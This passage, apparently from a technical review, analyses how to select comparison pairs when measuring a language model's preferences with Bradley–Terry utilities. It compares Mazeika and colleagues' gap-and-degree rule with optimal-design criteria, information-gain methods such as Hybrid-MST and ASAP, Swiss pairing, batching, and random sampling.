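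In the second round, the degrees differ for the first time. The lowest degree sum is 4, for the three pairs among the child, the mug and the legal translation. Of these pairs, only the mug and the translation are also close. The nearest outcome that the child hasn't been compared with is the parrot, 1.78 away, and ten of the 16 remaining pairs have smaller gaps. The child won't get a third partner until the gap filter is relaxed enough to pass almost every pair, or until the rule runs out of candidates and adds random pairs.

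### The first rounds with 500 outcomes

The tie in the first round happens with any number of outcomes, because when every outcome has d partners, every pair has a degree sum of 2d. For 500 outcomes, 124,250 pairs remain unasked after the start. The degree filter's effect on them depends on how the software treats ties. If it keeps every pair at or below the cutoff, all of them pass, and the batch comes from the 12,425 pairs with the smallest gaps. If it keeps only pairs strictly below the cutoff, none pass, relaxing Q doesn't help, and the whole first batch is random. If it sorts the pairs and takes the first fifth, the choice may depend on the order in which the outcomes were listed. This last version is best avoided because it could favour whichever categories come first.

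The gap filter isn't much more reliable at this point. With a single cycle of 500 outcomes and 20 responses to each pair, a typical utility gap has a standard error of at least 4 Bradley–Terry units. If the utilities are spread evenly over 20 units, the filter is meant to find gaps of about 1 unit or less. Most pairs that look close in the first fit therefore look close only by chance, and starting with separate cycles makes this worse. The first batch is nearly random, which is useful in one respect, because it supplies long links that later rounds will avoid.

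From the second round on, both filters can narrow the choice of pairs. With 500 outcomes, if the filters were independent, 2 per cent of the unasked pairs would pass both. That is about 2,300 to 2,500 pairs, around five times the batch, so the filters would rarely need relaxing. Below about 225 outcomes, 2 per cent of the pairs is less than one batch, and the rule has to relax the filters every time. With 100 outcomes, finding 500 pairs in the second round takes three relaxations, which raises P to 34 and Q to 68, so the default rule is not very selective on a list of that size.

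### How wide a band it builds

Once the fit is accurate, the gap filter limits how far apart paired outcomes can be. On an evenly spread list of 500 outcomes, the closest tenth of pairs are less than about 26 places apart, or 5 per cent of the list. Pairs leave the pool once the model has answered them, so the cutoff widens to about 40 places by the last round.

A band of 26 places is wide enough to avoid the worst problem with comparing only neighbours, because it exceeds Chen's threshold of about √N places, which is 22 for 500 outcomes. Because P is a percentage, the band widens in proportion to the list and stays above √N for any evenly spread list of more than about 400 outcomes. When the outcomes span 20 units of utility, 26 places cover about 1 unit, so the design resembles the one that did best in the earlier comparison, which compared each outcome with random partners within 2 units.

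Utilities in a real list are unlikely to be evenly spread. If the fitted utilities follow a bell curve, an outcome in the middle of a list of 500 has about 70 others within the first cutoff. An outcome two standard deviations from the mean has about ten, and one at three standard deviations has fewer than one. These outlying outcomes are in the same position as the child in the example. Their degree stays low, which should give them priority, but a pair has to pass both filters, and their pairs fail the one on the utility gap.

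Relaxing the filters can eventually bring outcomes at the ends of the scale into more comparisons. As the outcomes in the middle gain partners, the pairs with the lowest degree sums increasingly involve outcomes at the ends, fewer pairs pass both filters, and P and Q may have to rise. How often this happens depends on the list. Readers of a preference study usually care most about the ends of the scale, so a study using this rule should report the degrees of its highest and lowest outcomes along with the average degree.

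### What the two scores leave out

The rule selects pairs by the gap between their means and ignores the fitted variances, although the model fitted after every round estimates them. Under that model, the choice is close to even when the gap is small compared with √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²]. If two outcomes are 0.3 apart and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the language model should choose the better one 98 per cent of the time. If they are 1 unit apart with standard deviations of 2, its choices should split 64 to 36, so asking about this second pair is far more informative. The rule selects the first pair instead because its means are closer.

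This makes some sense, because a rule that relied on poorly estimated variances in the early rounds could choose pairs based on noise. Studies that give every outcome the same variance avoid the issue, because the pair with the smallest gap is then always the most even choice. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* takes this approach.

The rule also doesn't directly measure how uncertain each mean is. It uses degree as a proxy, which counts an outcome's partners regardless of how much information each comparison provides. The rule therefore treats two outcomes as equally well covered if one has won every response against 36 much worse partners and the other has had 36 close matches, even though the first outcome's utility has no finite estimate without a penalty.

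Neither score detects bottlenecks, because each is computed for two outcomes at a time and doesn't measure how the rest of the graph connects them. Suppose 250 outcomes cluster tightly around one utility and 250 around another, 4 units higher. Half of the random starting pairs, about 250, will cross between the groups, and so will about half of a nearly random first batch. After that, the fit separates the groups, so every close pair lies inside one of them and the rule adds no more crossings.

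With only those 500 or so crossing pairs, the standard error of the distance between the groups is at least about 0.075. If 9,000 pairs were drawn at random, about 4,500 would cross, and the minimum would be about 0.025. Using fewer crossing pairs leaves the rule more responses for placing outcomes within each group. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, but it is a poor one if the study's main claim is about how far apart the groups are.

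Finally, the rule chooses all 500 pairs of a batch from one fit, without considering which outcomes they share. In the worked round, three of the four pairs formed a triangle, so 60 of the 80 new responses compared the same three outcomes with one another. Two of these comparisons already predict the third, so the third adds less information than its small gap suggests.

Batches also make the degrees overshoot. Pairs among the least-compared 45 per cent of outcomes make up roughly a fifth of all pairs (0.45² ≈ 0.2). If the batch came only from those pairs, about 225 outcomes would gain four or five partners each, and the others would gain none. In the next round the priorities would reverse. This evens out over 17 rounds, but not over the two or three used for a short list. Smaller batches would reduce both effects, but they need more fits and more waiting, because a study can send a batch's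 10,000 prompts all at once and must then collect the answers before choosing the next batch.

### Pseudolabels

Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional last phase. After the final round, the fitted utility model predicts the result of every pair the language model was not asked about. If the confidence of a prediction exceeds a threshold, the procedure adds it to the data as a "pseudolabel", as though the language model had given that answer. The utility model is then refitted once more.

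The invented answers, or pseudolabels, contain no new evidence about the model's preferences, but they can far outnumber the real ones. On the evenly spread list of 500 outcomes, a threshold of 95 per cent would add about 90,000 pseudolabels to 9,000 real pairs.

The effect of pseudolabels on the fit depends on how the software records them. If each pseudolabel is the predicted probability itself, say 0.96, a maximum likelihood fit without a penalty already matches it, so refitting returns the same utilities. If the software rounds 0.96 up to 1, refitting pushes the two outcomes further apart than the responses suggested, which can bias the fitted distances. It is therefore hard to see a good reason to use pseudolabels in a study that reports how much more a model values one outcome than another.

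### Details that a replication has to fix

The published description leaves several choices open:

- how the percentile filters treat ties
- whether P and Q return to 10 and 20 after a round in which they were relaxed
- how confident a prediction must be to become a pseudolabel, and whether the software rounds it
- whether the last batch is cut short to meet the budget

The pseudocode never resets P and Q, so if it is followed literally, one difficult round would loosen the filters for the rest of the run. Mazeika and colleagues released their code, and any working program needs a definite choice on these points, so researchers who reuse the rule should report the settings they used as well as cite the paper.

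Later studies have departed from the original protocol. Mazeika and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used a temperature of 0 and described this as matching the original protocol. At 0, a model gives essentially the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt, so a pair shown in both orders can only come out as 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2, however often the researchers repeat it. The effect on the ranking may be small, since Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted means from different temperatures correlated above 0.99 for both models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The number of responses had a larger effect on GPT-4o's means.

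*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts each unreadable response, such as a refusal or a garbled answer, as half a vote for each outcome. This is harmless when such responses are rare, but *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, refused about 35 per cent of the time on harmful requests. At that rate, half votes would reduce a unanimous preference to 82.5 per cent and cap the fitted gap for that pair at about 1.6 Bradley–Terry units. The gap filter would then treat the two outcomes as closer than they are and choose the wrong comparisons for the refused task.

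*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) departs further from the original method, adapting it to a bank of 500 concepts. It runs five rounds and gives each item five partners per round, for 12,500 comparisons, or 10 per cent of all pairs. This quota guarantees partners for outcomes at the ends of the scale, whereas the percentile filters don't. The study also fixes every standard deviation at 1 and reads the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model instead of sampling 20 responses. It makes one call per comparison, so it covers more pairs than Mazeika and colleagues did with about a fourteenth of the calls. However, it presents each pair in one random order instead of averaging over both, so any bias towards one letter stays in each individual result, although most of it should cancel across an item's 50 or so comparisons.

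## What other rules choose pairs by expected information?

Mazeika and colleagues use a small utility gap and a low degree as signs that a pair is worth asking about. Other rules calculate how much a response would narrow the estimates and pick the pairs with the largest expected gain. Most of them come from sports scheduling, image-quality testing and search-engine evaluation, where every comparison requires a match or a person's time. They define gain differently, so they choose different pairs.

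### Optimal design

In experimental design, the three standard criteria D, A and E each summarize the errors of a fit in one number. For pairwise comparisons, all three can be computed from the graph Laplacian of the responses collected so far.

Suppose researchers can collect one more response comparing outcomes x and y. Let I be the response's Fisher information, which is p(1 − p) under Bradley–Terry, and let R be the effective resistance between x and y, which is the variance of their fitted gap.

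| Criterion | What it minimises | Gain from one more response |
|---|---|---|
| D | Volume of the region of plausible utilities | I·R |
| A | Average variance of the gaps between all pairs | I·S / (1 + I·R) |
| E | Variance of the worst-determined pattern of utilities | about I·[v(x) − v(y)]² |

S is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's voltage and the average voltage when one unit of current flows from x to y. The pattern v is the one the responses determine least well, scaled so that the squares of its entries sum to 1.

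The D criterion scores a pair by multiplying how informative a response would be by how uncertain the utility gap is. The A criterion also includes how much the response would improve the estimates for the rest of the list, so it best fits the goal of most preference studies. The E criterion is mainly useful for avoiding bottlenecks, where too few comparisons connect two parts of the list.

With N outcomes, D and A require the inverse of the Laplacian, which takes about N³ operations to compute once and about N² to update after each response. Scoring all the pairs takes about N² more. E requires only one eigenvector. If all responses are equally informative, the best pair under E consists of the outcomes with the highest and lowest entries in that eigenvector.

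Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, used the E criterion. Finding the best set of pairs exactly is NP-hard, so they added pairs one at a time and recomputed the eigenvector after each. They tested this on film ratings from Yahoo users, counting each user who had rated two films as one comparison between them. This gave 8.3 million comparisons among 2,367 films. The spectral gap was only 154, although that many comparisons could in principle give about 7,000. Adding 832 chosen comparisons, 0.01 per cent of the total, raised the gap to 333, while adding 832 random ones left it unchanged. Most of the improvement came from joining two weakly connected parts of the graph.

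Greatly increasing the spectral gap can reduce error only slightly. In the 2011–12 season, 246 American college football teams played 1,430 games, mostly within their own conferences, and the schedule had a spectral gap of 0.70. Osting and colleagues built a schedule with the same number of games and a spectral gap of 6.63, more than nine times as large. Their figures for the A criterion imply that the average variance of the estimated difference between two teams would be 18 per cent lower than under the actual schedule and about 10 per cent lower than under a random one. They also simulated a smaller league of 119 teams and doubled its number of games. The total error fell by 34 per cent when they chose the extra games by their rule and by 23 per cent when they chose them at random.

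These results assume that each comparison gives a numerical score, such as a winning margin, with the same noise for every pair. The errors then depend only on the graph, so researchers can choose every pair before they see a response. Forced choices don't meet this assumption. The worst-determined pattern often runs from one end of the scale to the other, so if a rule ignored I, it would keep selecting pairs such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, where the answer is certain. Including I avoids this problem, but I depends on the utilities, so researchers must estimate them first, which makes the design a form of active selection.

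### One set of utilities, two choices

The earlier worked round began by comparing eight outcomes in a single cycle, with 20 responses to each pair. The fitted utilities ranged from 0 for three hours of legal translation to 3.58 for curing a child. The next table gives scores for five of the pairs not yet compared.

| Unasked pair | Utility gap | I | R | I·R | Fall in average variance after 20 responses |
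|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New particle and $5,000 | 0.29 | 0.245 | 0.44 | 0.107 | 14% |
| Bicycle and concert ticket | 0.29 | 0.245 | 0.48 | 0.119 | 19% |
| $5,000 and parrot | 0.41 | 0.240 | 0.58 | 0.140 | 20% |
| $5,000 and bicycle | 0.81 | 0.213 | 0.54 | 0.115 | 18% |
| New particle and concert ticket | 1.39 | 0.160 | 0.57 | 0.091 | 20% |

A rule that picks the pair with the smallest gap would choose one of the first two pairs. The D criterion picks the $5,000 and the parrot, because a response to that pair is almost as informative and the gap has a larger variance, since the two outcomes are nearly opposite each other on the cycle. The particle and the $5,000 are a poorer choice because the model has already compared both with the child, which greatly reduces the uncertainty about the gap between them.

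The A criterion also picks the $5,000 and the parrot, with the particle and the ticket a close second, even though the model should choose the particle over the ticket four times out of five. Comparing the particle with the ticket would improve the estimates for the rest of the list far more than comparing the particle with the $5,000, although the latter is one of the two unasked pairs closest in estimated utility.

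### Expected information gain

Optimal design treats the current utilities as correct when it calculates I. Bayesian rules instead average over all the utilities that are still plausible. They describe these with a probability distribution and measure a gain by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Nobody knows the response in advance, so the score averages over both possibilities:

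gain(x, y) = P(x wins) · KL(after x wins ‖ before) + P(y wins) · KL(after y wins ‖ before)

For a single pair there is a simpler form. Let h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the entropy of a response, which is highest when p is 0.5. Then

gain(x, y) = h(average p) − average h(p)

where the averages run over the plausible values of the utility gap. The first term is the total uncertainty about the response, and the second is the part that would remain if the utilities were known exactly.

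Suppose earlier responses put the gap between two outcomes at 0, with a standard error of 0.1. The next response is equally likely to favor either outcome, but its information gain is only about 0.001, because the fit already predicts those odds. Another pair, with a gap of 1.5 and a standard error of 1, has a gain of about 0.07, more than 50 times as much. A rule based only on gaps would choose the first pair. Once the standard errors are small, the gain is close to ½·I·R, so information gain and the D criterion choose the same pairs. In the example with eight outcomes, both already choose the $5,000 and the parrot.

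Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, used this kind of gain to schedule whole rounds of a tournament. Their method finds the set of pairs that uses every player once and has the largest total gain. This is a matching problem, which standard algorithms solve in about N³ steps per round for N players. In simulations with at least 16 rounds, the method did better than both random pairing and the system used in chess tournaments. Most chess tournaments have fewer rounds than that, but a preference study with 500 outcomes and 9,000 pairs would have 36 rounds of 250 pairs each.

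*Crowd-BT*, the method that Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed, also chooses who should answer. Each annotator k has a reliability η, the probability of agreeing with the true preference, so that

P(k chooses x over y) = η·p + (1 − η)(1 − p)

An annotator with η = 0.5 answers at random and adds nothing to the fit. A question's score is the information gained about the two utilities plus γ times the information gained about η, so a larger γ puts more effort into testing annotators. After each response, the method updates only the two utilities and that annotator's η, which takes the same time however long the list is. Choosing the next question takes much longer because the method scores every pair with every annotator.

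Chen and colleagues tested the method on 491 documents that 624 people had compared for reading difficulty. Scoring every possible pairing of two documents with an annotator takes about 75 million calculations per step. They report reaching 90 per cent of the best accuracy with 3 per cent of the comparisons, or about 380 of 12,728. That accuracy is only about 63 per cent, because their best fits put about 70 per cent of document pairs in the right order, and guessing would get 50 per cent. 380 comparisons are also too few to connect 491 documents, so the results must have depended partly on the method's starting assumptions. A study of one language model has only one annotator, so the rule reduces to ordinary information gain.

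Crowd-BT treats the errors in different utilities as independent. In *Hybrid-MST*, Li, Mantiuk and colleagues (2018) use all the variances and covariances from a Bradley–Terry fit to find the distribution of each pair's gap, then calculate the gain with the entropy formula above. Their method selects the single best pair each time until it has collected N(N − 1)/2 responses, then switches to batches of N − 1 pairs. They chose that point based on simulations with 10 to 40 items, where single pairs generally did better before it and batches did better after it.

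In a simulation with 60 items and 10 per cent of responses reversed, Hybrid-MST needed 75 per cent fewer comparisons to match the accuracy of comparing every pair 15 times. It still used about 6,700 comparisons, nearly four for each possible pair, so the result is weak evidence about sparse designs. The switching point also comes too late for long lists. For 500 outcomes, it comes after 124,750 responses, more than two-thirds of the 179,300 that Mazeika and colleagues collected per model.

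*Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing and Information Gain* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) presents ASAP, which measures the expected information gain over the whole list of outcomes. For each candidate pair, ASAP calculates how every utility estimate would change after either response. Choosing a pair this way takes on the order of N²(N + t) operations, where N is the number of outcomes and t is the number of responses so far. ASAP usually skips pairs whose result is easy to predict, which reduces the computation by up to 80 per cent.

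Mikhailiuk and colleagues compared ASAP with seven earlier methods, which did not include random sampling, on 20 simulated items. ASAP had the lowest error whether the true scores were close together or far apart. A version that updated only the two compared items did about as well as other information-gain rules, so ASAP's advantage seems to come from the full update, which covers all the items. They then simulated 200 items with scores between 0 and 5. ASAP needed 7,065 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.15, and Hybrid-MST needed 10,550. Part of that difference may come from batching, because ASAP used batches throughout, while Hybrid-MST switches to them only at 19,900 comparisons and had not yet done so.

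ASAP is weak on graphs with bottlenecks because it too stores a variance for each utility but no covariances. If two clusters are poorly linked, all the utilities in one cluster can be wrong by the same amount. The gaps within that cluster are then accurate, but the gaps between the clusters are not. ASAP can't distinguish these two kinds of gap without covariances. Hybrid-MST can, because it uses them.

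### Sorting and Swiss pairing

A Swiss tournament pairs outcomes at random in the first round. In each later round, it ranks them by their results so far and pairs those with similar records that have not yet been compared. This only requires sorting the N outcomes, which takes about N log N steps, and finding opponents, without fitting a model between rounds. Each outcome is compared once per round, so all outcomes have the same number of comparisons.

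Swiss pairing leaves far fewer outcomes undefeated or winless than random pairing does. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same comparison and its preferences never form a loop. After nine Swiss rounds with 500 outcomes, about one outcome is undefeated and one is winless, because each round halves both groups. With nine random partners each, about 100 of the 500 would be undefeated or winless. The Zermelo–Ford condition still fails for a model this consistent, but when a model's answers vary a little between close outcomes, Swiss pairing finds those outcomes much sooner.

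Sorting schemes measure the distances between items less accurately than information-gain rules do. In Mikhailiuk and colleagues' simulations, Swiss pairing and Quicksort had larger errors in the fitted scores than the information-gain rules at every spread of scores. The information-gain rules had no clear advantage at recovering the order of the items. A related rule from online gaming, which matches players of similar skill, did well when the true scores were far apart but was among the worst when they were close, because looking for a close match helps less when all the items have similar scores.

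### Rules for finding the best items

Many selection rules are designed to find good options, so they don't need to measure bad ones. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on decisions from preference data, contrasts measurement, which tries to reduce uncertainty, with reward maximisation, which tries to choose well despite it. In a dueling bandit problem, for example, a program repeatedly picks two options and learns only which is better. It tries to minimise regret, the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best available. Thompson sampling, a common method, draws one plausible set of utilities at random and chooses as if it were true, so it soon stops picking options that look poor in nearly every draw.

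Searching only for the best outcome would leave out much of the scale in a preference study. A simple knockout tournament finds the best of 500 outcomes in 499 comparisons if the model is consistent. But 250 outcomes lose their first comparison and never appear again, so a researcher can't tell from the responses whether one of them is slightly disappointing or catastrophic. A researcher asking how much a model values human lives needs to know that, even though it isn't needed for choosing a film to recommend.

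Leaderboards for language models have a different aim again. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, shows a user two anonymous responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. The items are now the language models themselves, and people supply the judgements. The rule that its developers described in 2024 drew each pair of models with a probability proportional to

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and s measures how much the estimated win rate varies from vote to vote. The difference is roughly how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval. For the same s, a pair with 100 votes would come up about eight times as often as a pair with 400. This keeps the win rates of individual pairs precise, but it gives no special weight to links between distant parts of a scale.

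*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models without placing them on a scale. A sorting algorithm picks two models to compare, and a sequential test collects human judgements until the evidence is strong enough to decide which is better.

The test works like a series of bets. Each model starts with evidence of 1. If the bet is ν and every prompt is equally likely to come up, a judgement in a model's favour multiplies its evidence by 2ν, and one against multiplies it by 2(1 − ν). The test stops when either model's evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5 per cent. At ν = 0.75, eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. If ν equals the true win rate, the expected number of judgements is roughly

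ln(1/α) / [ν ln 2ν + (1 − ν) ln 2(1 − ν)]

This gives about 23 judgements for a win rate of 75 per cent and about 600 for a win rate of 55 per cent.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues allow a higher error rate on close pairs, which would otherwise take many judgements to settle. They also use a language model to predict which prompts will best separate the two competitors. On data for 46 models from the successor to Chatbot Arena, the quicksort version of their method used 9.7 per cent of the available judgements. Its order agreed with people's preferences 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 62.6 per cent for a Bradley–Terry fit to all the data and 50 per cent for a random order. On two other datasets, it used 6.8 and 21.8 per cent of the judgements, and its agreement with people's preferences was within half a percentage point of the Bradley–Terry fit's.

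These savings wouldn't carry over to a study that needs utilities. The test may use 600 judgements to decide which of two nearly equal items is ahead, when a scale could place them close together with a small error. On a lopsided pair, it stops after eight unanimous judgements, which settle the order but put no upper limit on the fitted gap.

### Choosing a whole batch at once

A language model can answer thousands of questions in parallel, so a rule that waits for each response before choosing the next pair wastes most of that speed. On a laptop, Li and colleagues needed about 3 seconds per pair to choose from 100 items with Hybrid-MST one pair at a time, but only 0.03 seconds per pair when they chose 99 together. The time for a single choice grew roughly with the square of the number of items. At that rate, choosing 9,000 pairs one by one for 500 outcomes would take nearly eight days, while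 choosing them in batches of 499 would take under half an hour. A faster computer would shorten both times by the same factor.

The simplest way to fill a batch is to score every pair and take the pairs with the highest scores. In the example with eight outcomes, the four pairs with the highest I·R are the first four in the table, and three of them include the $5,000. The utility of the $5,000 is uncertain, so every pair that includes it scores well. But the first few responses about it would remove much of that uncertainty and make further responses about it less valuable.

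The waste is greater when a graph has a bottleneck. In the earlier graph of two clusters joined by one pair, every pair that crosses between the clusters has a very high resistance, so the 500 best-scoring pairs would all be crossing pairs. The first twenty would remove most of the variance between the clusters, and most of the other 480 comparisons would be more useful within the clusters.

Hybrid-MST and ASAP avoid this by choosing a spanning tree, a set of N − 1 pairs that connects all the outcomes without forming a loop. They give each pair a length of 1 divided by its information gain and find the tree with the smallest total length. With I·R in place of the gain, the tree for the eight outcomes has these pairs:

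- $5,000 with the parrot, the bicycle, the particle and the mug
- the bicycle with the ticket and the legal translation
- the child with the parrot

The child gets a third partner immediately, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' rule didn't select it in either of the rounds worked through earlier. A tree includes every outcome in at least one comparison per batch but doesn't cap the number, and the $5,000 appears in four of the seven pairs. Glickman and Jensen's matching limits each outcome to one comparison per round, but the pairs in a single round are then disconnected from one another.

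Batches can improve accuracy as well as speed. Mikhailiuk and colleagues also ran ASAP without spanning trees, choosing one pair at a time. Although this version used the latest information for each choice, its results got worse relative to the tree version as responses accumulated. They attribute this to uneven comparisons, since it compared some items far more often than others. A tree may also protect against early mistakes, because it includes every outcome even when the current fit is wrong about which ones need more comparisons.

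A program can also choose the pairs of a batch one at a time without waiting for the responses. Under Bradley–Terry, the expected fall in variance depends on the predicted probability p, not on which outcome the model will choose. After picking a pair, the program can therefore update the variances as though the responses had arrived, then pick the next pair from the new scores. In the graph with two clusters, pairs that cross between the clusters would lose their advantage after the first few picks. Each pick takes about N² operations, so a batch of 500 pairs from 500 outcomes needs a few hundred million, which takes about a second. Because p stays fixed throughout the batch, a bad early fit affects all 500 choices.

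Researchers can also reserve part of each batch for long links. *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design*, a specification for ranking software, divides each round between comparisons that refine the local order and comparisons that connect the whole scale. For the latter, it links items to a small set of anchors, which it updates as the ranking changes. A companion document, *Design*, covers lists that start as separate sets. It compares items from each set with items from a central one, choosing the links by the D criterion. An anchor helps only if its utility is close enough to the other item's for the answer to be uncertain, so a list that runs from a coffee mug to an asteroid impact needs anchors at several levels of utility.

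## When does active selection beat random sampling?

Active selection can help most when random pairs usually get one-sided answers, as they often do in preference studies. In theory, it could cut the number of responses needed by a factor of about four for 500 outcomes with widely spread utilities. But nobody seems to have published a test of this on a language model's choices, and in some simulations and human data, active selection does no better than random sampling or does worse.

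### The claim for language models

Mazeika and colleagues state that their rule achieves "higher accuracy than random sampling for the same query budget" and refer to an appendix for the evidence. In both versions of their paper, that appendix describes the algorithm but gives no results comparing it with random sampling. They do test their fits on randomly chosen held-out pairs, which is the right basis for such a comparison, and GPT-4o's utilities predict 92 per cent of these pairs correctly. But they don't report the same figure for random sampling, so we can't tell how much the rule improved accuracy. No later study appears to have made this comparison.

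Accuracy would also be a poor way to detect the difference at their budget. In the earlier example, 500 outcomes were spread evenly over 20 Bradley–Terry units, with 36 partners each and 20 responses per pair. The standard error of a utility gap was 0.28 with random partners and 0.14 with random partners within 2 units, so fully random sampling would need four times as many responses to match the nearby partners. Yet it puts about 1.1 per cent of all pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 0.6 per cent for nearby partners, a difference of only half a percentage point. Noise in the held-out responses would shrink the measured difference to about a quarter of a point, which is too small to detect reliably with a thousand held-out pairs.

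The closest tests with language models gave discouraging results for active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studied a training method in which a language model learns from preferences between its own answers. Active selection gave little or no benefit over random sampling, though the study tried only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues studied how to choose prompts for comparing two language models, and found that picking the prompts with the most uncertain results consistently did worse than picking at random. Neither study fitted utilities to outcomes, so both are weak evidence about studies that do.

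Researchers could use Autenrieth's complete set of answers for 144 scenarios to compare active selection with random sampling directly, without collecting new data. A program could set aside a random sample of pairs for testing, hide the other answers, and let each method reveal about 2,000 of them, which is roughly the number Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives for 144 scenarios. Their default batch size would allow only four rounds of selection, so smaller batches would test active selection more fairly.

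### Why random graphs are hard to beat

If all pairs are about equally informative, no way of arranging the comparisons can do much better than a random graph. Suppose a study compares m pairs of N outcomes and each pair has weight 1. The diagonal entries of the graph Laplacian then add up to 2m, and so do its eigenvalues. One eigenvalue is always zero. The average variance of a utility gap, taken over all pairs of outcomes, is

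average variance = [2 / (N − 1)] × (sum of 1/λ over the other N − 1 eigenvalues)

When the eigenvalues have a fixed total, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest if they are all equal. Each eigenvalue is then 2m/(N − 1) and the average variance is (N − 1)/m, so no fixed design can have an average variance below (N − 1)/m.

For 500 outcomes and 9,000 pairs, the lower limit on average variance is 0.0554. A random regular graph of degree 36 has an average variance of 0.0572, only 3 per cent higher. At degree d, the excess is about 1/(d − 2), which is 100 per cent at degree 3, 25 per cent at degree 6 and 10 per cent at degree 12. Drawing each pair independently gives a slightly higher variance because some outcomes get fewer partners than others. Once each outcome has more than a dozen or so partners, improving the layout isn't worth much effort.

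This argument stops working when random pairs differ greatly in how much they tell us. The limit is really N − 1 divided by the total information, and a study can increase that total without collecting more responses, by replacing foregone conclusions with close pairs. If the utilities are spread evenly over r Bradley–Terry units, the average information from a response to a random pair is

(2/r) × [ln((1 + e^r)/2)/r − ½]

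Dividing 0.25 (the figure for an evenly split pair) by this average gives a rough upper bound on how many times more responses a well-connected random design needs than an ideal active design.

| Range of utilities | Average share choosing the better outcome | Average information per response | Ceiling on the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0.217 | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 79% | 0.145 | 1.7 times |
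| 10 | 88% | 0.086 | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 93% | 0.047 | 5.4 times |
| 40 | 97% | 0.024 | 10 times |

GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3 per cent falls between the rows for 10 and 20 units. If that average includes pairs that the active rule selected because they were close, random pairs from the same list would be even more one-sided. Autenrieth's data resemble the row for 20 units.

A real design can't achieve the maximum reduction in comparisons, because it also needs some pairs that are further apart to link distant parts of the scale. On the 20-unit list, sampling pairs within 2 units of each other cuts the number of comparisons needed by a factor of four, where the maximum is 5.4. Short lists may have no close pairs. If 20 outcomes span 100 units, neighbours are about 5 units apart, so the model chooses the better outcome 99 per cent of the time however the researchers pick the pairs.

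Close pairs can also run out. With 100 outcomes spread over 20 units, about 940 of the 4,950 pairs lie within 2 units of each other. Mazeika and colleagues' default settings would call for about 1,100 pairs, so even perfect selection would have to include some that are farther apart.

### How good the early estimates must be

The fourfold saving assumes that researchers already know which outcomes are close. In practice they have to learn this from the first responses, but rough estimates are good enough. The next table shows the results on the 20-unit list when a rule samples pairs whose outcomes appear to be within 2 units of each other.

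| Standard error of an estimated gap | Average information per response | Loss compared with knowing the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | about 7% |
| 2 | 0.14 | about 27% |
| 4 | 0.09 | about 53% |

A study with 720 responses per outcome could use a tenth of them to compare each outcome with 36 random partners, asking about each pair once in each order. With a mild penalty to keep the fit finite, this would bring the standard error to about 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues' random start leaves the standard error at 4 or more. It uses fewer responses per outcome (40 instead of 72) and far fewer partners.

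Active selection is riskier on very small budgets. Ten random responses per outcome would leave a standard error of 2 or more, and many of the fitted utilities would depend on the penalty. A selection rule could still avoid pairing a kayak with an asteroid impact, but it couldn't reliably identify which ordinary gifts were close in value.

In the basic example from Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, active selection achieves higher reliability than random sampling with fewer questions. But that example estimates only one user's position from questions about items. A study of 500 outcomes has to estimate the utilities of both outcomes in every comparison, so early errors have more chances to make the selection rule choose poor pairs.

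### Finding the top outcomes or the full order

The largest theoretical gains come from questions that don't require a full scale. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses how many comparisons it takes to sort items into groups, such as the top ten and the rest. An item's score is its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In each round, the algorithm compares every unresolved item with a random opponent and calculates a confidence interval for the item's score. Once the interval shows which group an item belongs to, the algorithm stops drawing opponents for it.

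The opponents are random throughout, so the saving comes entirely from dropping items early. Let τ₁ to τ_N be the scores in descending order. Apart from logarithmic factors, finding the top k items takes about

Σ 1/(τᵢ − τₖ₊₁)² over the top k items + Σ 1/(τₖ − τᵢ)² over the rest

comparisons with active selection. Random sampling takes about N/(τₖ − τₖ₊₁)², because it has to question every item as thoroughly as the two on the boundary. If neighbouring scores are 1/N apart, the active method needs on the order of N² comparisons and random sampling N³. If all the top items are tied with one another and so are all the rest, every item is equally hard to place and active selection saves nothing.

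The same theorem gives a less favourable result for a complete ranking. With scores 1/N apart, the algorithm must separate every item from its neighbours, which takes about N² comparisons per item and N³ in total, the same order as random sampling. Active selection helps with a full ranking when some items are isolated and easy to place, because it can use the remaining comparisons for the crowded parts of the list. A preference study that needs equally precise utilities for all its outcomes can't drop any early, so savings on the scale of the top-k result are unlikely.

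Heckel and colleagues also proved that knowing that choices follow a Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided every choice probability stays well away from 0 and 1. Their lower bound on the number of comparisons includes a constant that depends on the most lopsided pair. For Bradley–Terry, the constant is 0.07 if no outcome wins more than 75 per cent of the time against any other, but about 0.000008 if the limit is 99 per cent. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for lists with many near-certain choices.

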